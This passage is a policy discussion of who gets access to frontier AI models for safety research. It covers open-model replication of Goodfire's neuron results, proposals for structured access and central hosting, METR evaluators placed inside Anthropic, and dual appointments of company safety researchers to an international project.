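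Mistakes in research are much easier to catch when the models are open. Goodfire published its neuron results on 10 November. Within 18 days, inneratom-ai had tested the idea on 23 models, without needing anyone's permission, and found the block of neurons missing from the count. Nobody can check the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment in the same way. If all safety research happened inside AI developers, such errors would last longer, and a company would have little reason to look for the ones that made its models seem safe.

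Outside research also brings in people whom developers don't employ. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that structured access would let social scientists, ethicists and other non-technical experts, as well as AI researchers at universities, study industry models. It recommends common rules for granting access, rather than leaving each company to decide alone. Shevlane had gone further, suggesting a central organisation that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use them and for what.

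EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic describes the arrangement as a way to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, and it requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. The article also cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Six people inside one company can examine things that no outsider could, but they cannot replace the many groups that work on open models.

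Ho and colleagues proposed dual appointments, in which a company's safety researchers would also work for, or advise, the international project. This would keep their expertise in the company and give the project people who know how frontier models behave. They could point out, for example, that a method developed on open models was unlikely to work on the newest one, before anyone wasted a session on it. But they would also work alongside staff from rival companies, who could learn about their employer's training methods from them.
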